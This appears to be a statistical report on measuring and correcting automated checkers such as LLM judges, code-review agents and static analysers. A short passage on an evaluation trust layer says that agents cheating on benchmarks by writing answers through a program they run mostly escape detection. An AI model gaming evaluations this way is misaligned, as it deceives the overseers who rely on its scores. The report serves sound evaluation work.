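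Fatigue is hard to measure from the outside. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to comments from review agents, cites earlier work in which about 60% to 70% of comments written by language models remained unresolved. Some of those comments were presumably wrong, some trivial, and some correct but unread. Aviation researchers also recognise nuisance alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes these as alarms that are correct by the system's own rules but continue after the controller has dealt with the problem, because the automation hasn't detected the solution. A code reviewer that repeats a comment after a developer has fixed the bug in an unexpected way would be similarly irritating.

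Some readers do the opposite and check everything. Meta tested a tool that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments, to save code authors time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when the tool showed more patches, even if people only looked at them. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches their comments had prompted. Meta then collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view but left them visible to the code authors, who had to decide whether to use them.

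### People reading a model's criticism

A language model can give an argument for its flag, whereas a cockpit alarm is only a sound or a light. That argument can help a reader verify a true flag, but it can also lead them to accept a false one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, describe the bugs and rate criticisms of the altered code, then used these ratings to train CriticGPT. The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

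Some contractors started from a review written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the reviews people wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its criticism decided 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, 6% received a substantially lower rating. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than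 average. The 24% also includes any cases where the person believed a problem that the critic had invented.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment at Google DeepMind that separated the effect of a model's evidence from that of its verdict. The researchers built a model to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better.

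Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these difficult sentences after seeing different parts of the model's work. People who saw none of it were right 69.3% of the time. Most forms of help did not significantly change average accuracy, much like the 60% aid in Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, because two opposing effects cancelled out. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

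Showing people the search results and the quotations the model had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that improved their average accuracy, which rose to 73.3%. With this evidence, they were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. Accepting the model's confident verdicts and sending the rest to people with this evidence raised majority-vote accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

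The evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and did much better unaided. Showing them the model's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them perform significantly worse. A team that tests a checker's explanations on newcomers could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how those explanations affect its experienced staff.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two leading answers instead of one, so that, as with the evidence alone, they had no single verdict to defer to. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The 5.3-point gain wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the suggestions misled people.

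Verdicts can still be useful when the model is good and its claims are easy to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on cases in which a company that has bought a debt asks a court to rule without a response from the debtor. The court must check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. Their assistant gives a verdict on each requirement and quotes the passages in the case file that support it. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster.

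Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer sound cases:

| Requirement | Defective cases | Precision, alone | Precision, with assistant | Sensitivity, alone | Sensitivity, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 41% | 57% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34% | 57% | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 46% | 49% | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 30% | 57% | 79% | 86% |
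| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 12% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

The unaided students raised more false alarms than the automated checker, and their precision was at most 46% on every requirement. People who reject a checker for its false alarms often assume that human reviewers raise few. However, there were few defective cases, and the students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four.

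The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. Worledge and colleagues found that the gains from good advice outweighed these losses. This doesn't contradict the experiment at Google DeepMind, because the raters there saw verdicts that were wrong four times in ten, while the legal assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. A student who agreed with the assistant was therefore usually right.

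Reading the same AI critique may also make people's judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a scientific paper gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people and one paper are too few to establish an effect, but if the effect is real, asking several people to check a model's findings provides less protection than it seems to. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) still lists, as a question for future studies, whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

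### Models reading a checker's flags

Increasingly, another model reads the flags, changes the code and reruns the checker. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested how three models respond to warnings from static analysers. In one of its methods, the analyser runs after each line the model writes. If it raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue.

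Many of the warnings were false. On a benchmark chosen because analysers tend to flag its solutions, 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs were secure. A second benchmark asked for web applications that accept connections from outside their container, and the analyser warned against the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked without the warning, even though the prompt told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

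A tired developer who ignores a false alarm leaves working code alone. The models had the opposite fault, which the paper calls overcompliance. Suppose that a repair loop hands the running example's 135 flags to a model. Nobody reads them, so the reading cost is zero. If the model repairs all 40 defects correctly, it adds 4,000. As before, a change that breaks a sound item costs 100:

| Share of false flags that lead to a broken item | Damage | Value of the loop |
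|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 3,050 |
| 42% | 4,000 | 0 |
| 95% | about 9,000 | about −5,000 |

At the rate seen with the network setting, a checker breaks even at a precision of about 49%. A checker with a precision of 30% would therefore do serious harm in this loop, though it is well worth using if people read its flags critically.

False alarms do more damage when a loop repeats until the checker raises no flags, as many loops do. A developer who rejects a false flag usually doesn't have to deal with it again, but a model that correctly leaves the code alone gets the same flag in the next round. Suppose that in each round, independently, the model has a 10% probability of changing the code in response to a false flag. The probability that it does so within five rounds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If each of those changes breaks something, the loop's value drops from 3,050 to about 110.

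One of the older methods in the same study repairs programs until the analyser Bandit gives no more warnings. It changed the address on which the web applications listen for connections, and the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%. After the repairs, none of the applications from the two smaller Qwen2.5 models worked.

The usual measures can miss such damage. With the method that interrupts the model as it writes, the share of DeepSeek's web applications that the analyser Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that the testers could attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that both worked and resisted attack also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. An application that nobody can reach is hard to attack, so the attack rate can fall because applications are broken.

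A loop that stops when the checker reports no problems also relies on it completely, whereas a person might read the code anyway. On a third benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the loop would have left nearly all of them unchanged.

A loop can help despite false alarms. On the benchmark where about half the flags were false, the interrupting method raised DeepSeek's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some unnecessary changes are harmless, such as replacing one XML parser with a safer one that works the same way. DeepSeek also left some flagged code in place. Many of the tasks called for requests to web addresses that a program builds as it runs, and DeepSeek kept these requests in 53.4% of the cases where a rule flagged them. The study used small and medium models on single files. An agent that can start the application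 and try to connect to it might notice that it had broken something.

Telling the models to put the task first didn't work, so the paper recommends removing warnings that conflict with the specification before a model sees them. It also suggests letting the model either fix a finding or use the specification to explain why the code needs the flagged behaviour. This only helps if the loop accepts a good explanation as a reason to stop.

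## Measuring a checker against known answers

All the calculations so far assume we know the checker's error rates. People measure those rates by comparing the checker's verdicts with known answers, and they call this calibration. Calibration also means adjusting a checker's scores to match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the items with a score of 30% are defective. The two tasks are separate, so a team can know a checker's sensitivity and specificity precisely even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

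### Labelling passed items as well as flags

Labeling the flagged items takes the least extra work, because people read them anyway. In the running example, reading all 135 flags shows that 40 are right, so precision is 30%. These labels can't be used to measure sensitivity, because every missed defect is among the 865 passed items. The checker could have raised the same 135 flags whether it missed no defects or 400.

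To estimate sensitivity, someone also has to read a random sample of the passed items. Suppose a team reads one in five of them, or 173, and finds two defects. Each item in the sample stands for five, so the team estimates ten misses and a sensitivity of 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the team forgets to multiply by five, it gets a sensitivity of 40 out of 42, or 95%, and a false positive rate of 95 out of 266, or 36%, instead of 10%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, applies such weights and also reports the unweighted figure.

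Even with the right weights, two defects are very little evidence. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 33 misses, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

The team might also find no defects. If a share *p* of the passed items are defective, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after finding no defects in *n* items, the team can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. With 100 passed items, the limit is 3%, or 26 misses among the 865, and sensitivity could be as low as 61%. With 300 items, the limit is 1% and sensitivity is at least 82%. The checker really missed ten defects, and a sample of 100 has a 29% chance of containing none of them.

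The people who label items also need a way to find mistakes that doesn't depend on the checker. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) studied language models that recommend items from a catalogue but sometimes invent them. A text-matching program compared each recommended title with the catalogue. In an early round of labelling, the annotator chose from possible matches that the program itself had retrieved, so the annotator couldn't see any match the program had missed. The program appeared to find every match on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search.

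If a checker never flags anything, people can discover the problem only by reviewing items it passed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. By the 3/*n* rule, the gate's sensitivity to such defects was at most 3/23, or about 13%. It missed them because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected those notes to the gate.

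### Seeded errors

Collecting enough real defects is slow when they are rare. At a base rate of 5%, someone has to read about 1,000 items to find 50. Planting 50 defects in sound items and counting how many the checker flags is much quicker. If it flags 40, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. OpenAI's contractors did something similar when they inserted bugs into code for CriticGPT to find. If the checker flags the unaltered items just as often, it isn't responding to the defects, as happened with some of the models Fort tested on the repaired FreeBSD function.

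This method has a weakness, because planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. One of its checks looks for AI agents that passed a benchmark task by writing down the right answer without doing the work. It flags any answer that it can't trace to the commands the agent ran or the files it read. People examined all 63 flags for two agents by hand, and every flag was right. By the 3/*n* rule, the share of wrong flags could still be nearly 5%, but precision was clearly high.

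To test for misses, Sediqin and colleagues planted the correct answer in runs that the check had passed. The check then flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the planted answer had no source. It flagged only 2 of the 45 in which a program run by the agent had written the answer, because the answer then looks like a computed result. Both groups contained planted cheating, so 2 in 45 is a sensitivity of 4%, not a low false positive rate. The researchers acknowledge that the check doesn't catch this kind of cheating.

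The check's overall sensitivity therefore depends on how agents really cheat. If half of the cheating agents wrote the answer through a program, the check would catch about half of all cases. A reader couldn't tell this from the perfect record on 63 flags or the 95% on the easier planted cases. Anyone who plants errors should plant several kinds, report the results for each kind separately, and include some errors that the checker's designers expect it to miss.

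### Turning scores into probabilities

The threshold rule from earlier says to flag an item if its probability of being defective is above the break-even precision. A checker's stated confidence can't be used for this until someone has compared it with the facts. Suppose the running example's checker reports these confidence levels for its five bands:

| Suspicion score | Confidence that the checker reports | Share defective |
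|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% | 80% |
| High | 80% | 32% |
| Medium | 60% | 11% |
| Low | 40% | 3% |
| Very low | 10% | 0.7% |

If a tenth of false flags lead to harmful changes, the break-even precision is 14%. A team that believed the reported confidence would flag the top four bands, for a value of 225. If it used the measured shares instead, it would flag only the top two, for a value of 2,590.

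A reliability diagram shows this kind of problem. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes making one by sorting labelled items by confidence, dividing them into bins, and plotting the average confidence in each bin against the share the model got right. For a checker, the second number is the share of items in the bin that were defective. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

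*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains three ways to correct scores that don't:

- Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed share in its bin, as the last column of the table does.
- Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting series of steps that never goes down as the score rises. If 9% of the items in one bin are defective but only 7% in the next bin up, it merges the two.
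- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It can work with fewer labels, but only if the true relationship has roughly that shape.

A still simpler method, temperature scaling, adjusts all the scores with a single number. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), it made a small grading model's probabilities almost perfectly calibrated. It did almost nothing for the models in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), while isotonic regression reduced the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome by 27.7% on data from Cameroon and 17.2% on data from Nigeria. With only two possible verdicts, temperature scaling can only move every score towards 50% or every score away from it, so it can't correct the scores in the table, which are all too high.

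The more flexible methods need more labels. If a team labels 100 items from the low band and finds three defects, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, so the team can't tell whether the band is above a break-even precision of 5%. Mistakes close to the threshold tend to lose little value. Flagging the low band by mistake would reduce the checker's original value of 3,325 by 400.

Calibration also can't add information that the scores don't contain. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins, but it can't separate the defective items from the sound ones within a bin. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 scores from medical experts to recalibrate a jury of language models that had graded too strictly. The average scores then matched the experts', but raising all the scores on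 a scale that stopped at 5 also squeezed them closer together. The problem was worse for Ravikumar's recommenders, whose average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 while the share of their recommendations that existed ranged from 39% to 99%, depending mostly on the catalogue. Setting a confidence threshold changed the share of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points.

Like precision, a calibrated score depends on the base rate. When 5% of all items are defective, 11% of the items in the medium band are defective. In a collection where only 0.5% of items are defective, that share would fall to about 1%, and a team that kept using the 11% figure would read far too many flags.

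### Correcting a total

Sometimes people only want to know how many items are defective, for example to decide whether code quality is improving. The number of flags is a poor answer, since the running example's checker flags 13.5% of the items when only 5% are defective. If its error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the total. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

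Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035/0.7 = 5%. The top of the fraction is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, which removes the flags that a collection with no defects would produce. The bottom, known as Youden's index or *J*, is the share of defective items the checker flags minus the share of sound items it flags. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

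Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade answers. Their formula gives the share of correct answers because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. The judge in their example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it accepts 78% of answers, the true share of correct ones is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 80%. In this report's terms, the judge flags 22% of answers and has a false positive rate of 10%, so the defect rate is (0.22 − 0.1) / 0.6, or 20%. The two versions always agree if each is used with its own terms.

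The correction can be large. A model that sorted Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency labelled 23.9% of them promotional, but *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) puts the corrected figure at 15.0%. The correction lowered the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The corrected educational figure depends heavily on whose labels are treated as correct, since one annotator's labels alone give 12.7% and the other's give 24.0%.

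### How uncertain the corrected total is

The formula is exact only if the error rates are. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate when people have to estimate them. Call the flagged rate *q*, measured on *n* items, and suppose there are *m* labelled sound items and *k* labelled defective ones. With *b*, *s* and *f* for the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate as before, the variance is

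[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m* + *b*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*k*] / (*s* − *f*)²

For the running example, the three terms contribute very different amounts:

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated from | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 50 labelled sound items | 5.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 50 labelled defective items | 0.4 points |
| Flagged rate | 1,000 checked items | 1.5 points |

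With a standard error of 5.8 points from specificity alone, the 95% interval around 5% runs from zero to about 16%. Reducing that standard error to one point takes about 1,700 labelled sound items. A small error in the false positive rate has a large effect because nearly all the items are sound. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling around ten items of each kind first, then using the rough error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Here, the formula gives a ratio of about 14 labelled sound items to each labelled defective one.

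A small sample can produce a negative corrected defect rate when the estimated false positive rate is higher than the flagged rate. With 50 labelled sound items, there is a 23% chance that the running example's checker wrongly flags seven or more. The estimated false positive rate is then at least 14%, and the corrected defect rate is below zero.

Ravikumar ran into this problem when correcting the rates at which four models invented film titles. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The published figures imply that the judge had wrongly rejected one of 40 real titles, which put its false positive rate at 2.5%, higher than three of the four raw rates. Ravikumar attributes the negative results to the small number of labels, since only three of the labelled titles were really missing from the film catalogue. But those three labels are used to estimate how often the judge catches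 an invented title, which affects the size of the corrected rate and not its sign.

A common remedy is to replace negative results with zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, keeps its corrected rates between 0 and 1 in this way. It uses them only as a check on the main results, which is sensible because a corrected rate of exactly zero usually results from too few labels rather than an absence of defects. The correction is also useless for a gate that flags nothing because, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their ordering agent, a flagged rate of zero gives no information about the true rate.

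Very rare defects are even harder to measure. If one item in 1,000 is defective and the checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it takes about 63,000 labelled sound items to bring the standard error down to half the true defect rate. *Counting the Uncounted* had a base rate of about this size and avoided the problem by applying the correction only to a subset of reports in which the flagged rate was about a thousand times higher.

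### Labelling without the correction

A team that can label items could ignore the checker, label a random sample and count the defects. In the running example, 475 random labels give a standard error of one percentage point. If the team used those labels to correct the checker's total, the standard error would be twice as large, even if the checker read an unlimited number of items.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats simple counting for the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the items are defective, which is the most favourable case, and about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

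Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two approaches. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes PPI as accepting that the judge is biased and using a small human-labelled set to measure and remove the bias. Suppose a team labels 200 random items from the running example and finds that 12 (6%) are defective, while the checker flagged 32 (16%). In this sample the checker overstated the defect rate by 10 points, so the team subtracts 10 points from the overall flagged rate of 13.5% and gets 3.5%.

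*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size and gives its variance. But the estimate is less precise here than simple counting. The checker is wrong on 10.5% of the items and only 5% are defective, so subtracting its errors adds more noise than it removes. Plain PPI would need about 980 labels for a standard error of one percentage point, compared with 475 for simple counting.

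A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by weighting the checker's verdicts according to how informative they are. It starts from the 6% defect rate in the labelled sample. That sample contained more flagged items than usual (16% instead of 13.5%), so it probably also contained more defects than usual, and the method lowers the estimate slightly. The best weight for this checker is about 0.28, which gives 6 − 0.28 × 2.5, or 5.3%. With the best weight, the checker can't make the estimate less precise than simply counting defects in the labelled sample. If its verdicts are uninformative, the weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

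### How much labelling a judge can save

The number of human labels a checker saves depends on how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study that would need *n* human labels without a model still needs at least *n*(1 − *ρ*²) with one, however many items the model rates, where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. In one of Kim's examples, *n* is 200 and *ρ*² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60 labels, and 2,000 model ratings reduce the number needed to 65. When *ρ*² is only 0.1, more ratings hardly help. In a study that would need 100 human labels without a model, doubling the model ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the labels needed from 95 to 92.

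The running example's checker has a *ρ*² of only 0.2, so it can save at most a fifth of the 475 labels. This limit is low mainly because of false alarms. Raising the checker's sensitivity to 100% would increase the maximum saving to 31%, while cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 63%. A checker that is well worth using to find defects may therefore do little to reduce the number of labels needed to count them.

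Kim also suggests assigning more labels to the types of item where the model agrees less with people. This reduced the total number of labels by up to 12.9% when the model was much better on one type than another, but by barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

The limit is stricter when the judge is no better than the model it is grading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no method of removing the judge's bias can save more than half the human labels in that case. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades, which might be possible if the judge can run the code or look up the answer. But a company testing its newest model with an older one should expect to need at least half as many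 human labels as it would without a judge.

### Reusing labels

Since labels are expensive, people want to reuse them for several collections or models. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a change in the base rate, but PPI doesn't. Suppose half the items a team labels are defective. The running example's checker would flag 45% of them and so appear to understate the defect rate by 5 points. PPI would add those 5 points to the 13.5% flagged in the full collection and get 18.5%, when the true rate is 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it takes only the error rates from the labeled set.

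That works only if the error rates really are the same for both collections, and for the same version of the checker. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when they differ. Two older models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and two other models judged their reasoning without seeing their final answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

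| Gemma's estimated lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. Mistral Large wrongly rejected only about 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma's. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. Mistral's *J* was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction multiplied the raw difference by more than 2.5. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, entirely on the wrong side of zero.

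Measuring each model separately removed that false confidence, but with Mistral as judge the intervals then ran from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler concludes that people should doubt every estimate when the judge is this poor.

Comparing models is difficult even for fairly accurate judges. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by 10 points, depending on the direction of its errors. Better models can also lose points for being right where the judge is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong, the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

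Correcting each system's score separately often leaves too much uncertainty to tell which system is better. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled items for each of two systems. After correction, the difference could have been anywhere from 15 points in favour of one system to 20 points in favour of the other.

Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model and comparing the judge's *J* across models before sharing error rates between them. A clear difference rules out sharing, but failing to find one isn't enough to justify it. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the judges' *J* didn't differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the method that gives the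 most favourable result.

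## Correcting a checker round by round

Once a team has measured its checker's errors, it can try to remove some of them. Each round of correction follows roughly the same steps:

1. Run the checker on a batch of items.
2. Read a sample of the flags and a sample of the passes, and record which verdicts are wrong.
3. Sort the errors by cause.
4. Change one thing, such as a rule, the wording of the prompt or the material that the checker receives.
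5. Run the new version on the old batch to see which verdicts changed, then on fresh items that nobody used to design the change.
6. Add the errors to a log, and test every later version against it.

Reading the passes in step 2 matters because a team that reads only the flags will find the checker's false alarms but not the problems it missed, so every change the team makes will tend to make the checker flag less.

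*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) automates the correction of bug checkers that a language model writes from past fixes to the Linux kernel. Each new checker scans the kernel for up to an hour or until it has raised 100 warnings. If there are at least 20, a model reviews five of them. If it judges more than one to be false, another model edits the checker, up to three times. KNighter accepts an edit only if the old false alarms disappear and the checker can still tell the original bug from its fix. Of 39 working checkers, 26 passed immediately, 11 passed after editing and two never did.

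Five warnings are a small sample, so a checker whose warnings are wrong half the time still has a 19% chance of giving at most one false alarm in five. After a model had filtered the accepted checkers' output, the researchers read the 90 remaining reports and found that 29 (32%) were false.

### Matching the change to the cause

| Cause of the error | What can remove it | What usually can't |
|---|---|---|
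| The code that makes an item safe is in another file | Giving the checker that file, or letting it look things up | A clearer definition |
| The definition of a defect is vague | A written standard, with examples just inside and just outside it | More context |
| A rule is wrong | Correcting the rule | Running the checker again |
| The verdict changes from run to run | A majority vote over several runs | A new exclusion |
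| The model can't follow the reasoning | A better model, or a tool that does that part of the work | Rewording the prompt |

Wrong rules are the easiest to repair. One of KNighter's checkers looked for pointers that a program uses without first testing whether they are empty. Kernel programmers often wrap such a test in "unlikely", a hint to the compiler that doesn't change the test's meaning, and the checker didn't recognise the wrapped version. Adding that version to the checker's rule removes the whole group of false alarms. Of the 29 false reports, 18 came from similar failures to handle the conditions under which a bug can occur. Another six came from applying a correct pattern too broadly, and five from a pattern that was too imprecise.

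Better definitions can help too. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues found in *ZeroFalse* (2025) that prompts with guidance on the specific type of defect consistently beat generic ones. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues put coding standards into the prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), because teams disagree about which warnings count as false.

But a model may not follow a new definition. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for answers to health questions, which should have reversed every verdict. Gemma changed only 16.8% of its verdicts, and LLaMA only 32.2%. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them, but a team should still check that a new definition changes the verdicts it should.

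Voting over repeated answers can correct only errors that vary between runs. Deshapriya and colleagues tried voting and debates between models on four sets of warnings that the models hadn't seen before. Neither helped in most cases, which suggests that the models were making the same mistakes each time. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested a basic prompt and seven alternatives for checking whether evidence supports a claim. All eight gave the wrong verdict on the same 49 of 120 claims, so choosing a different one of those prompts could not have fixed these errors. Forty of the 49 were false alarms.

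### One round of the running example

Suppose a team reads the running example's 135 flags and finds that 60 of the 95 false ones concern code used only for testing. It tells the checker to ignore that code, which also removes four true flags:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 40 | 36 |
| False flags | 95 | 35 |
| Precision | 30% | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3.7% |
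| Net value | 3,325 | 3,245 |

The change makes the checker worth 80 less, although a team that tracks only precision would see it as a great success. Skipping 60 false flags saves 300, but the four lost true flags were worth 95 each, or 380 in total.

As with the score bands, flags are worth reading if they are right more often than the break-even precision of 5%. Of the 64 flags removed, 4 (6.25%) were right. Removing them raised overall precision, since this was far below the average of 30%, but they were still worth reading.

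A narrower exclusion might do better. If it removed 50 false flags and only one true flag, precision would be 46%, lower than with the broad exclusion, but the checker would be worth 3,480.

The broad exclusion could still be the right choice if people read a shorter list more carefully. If readers of the long list wrongly dismiss just one of its 40 true flags, its value falls to 3,225, which is less than the short list is worth if its readers dismiss none. The short list is also worth more if readers act on the same share of true flags in both lists and that share is below 80%, because a true flag that people may ignore is worth less. And if a tenth of false flags lead to harmful changes that each reduce the value by 100, the exclusion raises the value from 2,375 to 2,895. But if a caught defect is worth 1,000, the exclusion lowers the value by 3,680.

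The team can notice the four lost flags only by comparing the old output with the new one. Even then, if it spot-checks 20 of the 64 removed flags, it has a 21% chance of seeing none of the four true ones.

### Corrections that fail on new items

A change can work well on the items that inspired it but badly on others. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody writes a rule for a particular item. Suppose a team tries ten prompts that all have a true sensitivity of 80% and make independent errors. On 50 labelled defects, the best of the ten will catch about 88% on average. If the team chooses that prompt, it will still catch only about 80% of new defects on average.

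In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two versions of a system each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 fresh examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separating the work into three stages, called Explore, Select and Evaluate. A team can look for ideas in one set of labelled items, choose between prompts on another and measure the chosen prompt on a third. If it then changes the prompt because of the results on the third set, it needs new items for the next measurement.

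Fresh items should also come from the setting where the checker will be used. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a filter for security warnings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.910 on a standard benchmark but 0.372 on warnings from real open-source projects.

Exclusions also stay in effect after the reason for them has gone. The team in the running example excluded test code because most flags there were false. If someone later copies a real password into a test file, the checker won't report it, so there will be no flag for anyone to review. A sensible precaution is to record why each exclusion exists and regularly read a few of the flags it suppresses.

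Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, use "over-pruning" for a related failure, in which an edit that silences a false alarm also silences the true one. One KNighter checker looked for loops that read past the end of an array. It flagged the repaired code as well as the original bug because it didn't take into account that the repair had shortened the loop. The easy way to silence the false alarm would be to stop checking for that kind of access, but the checker would then miss the bug too. A proper correction makes the checker compare the highest position the loop reads with the size of the array.

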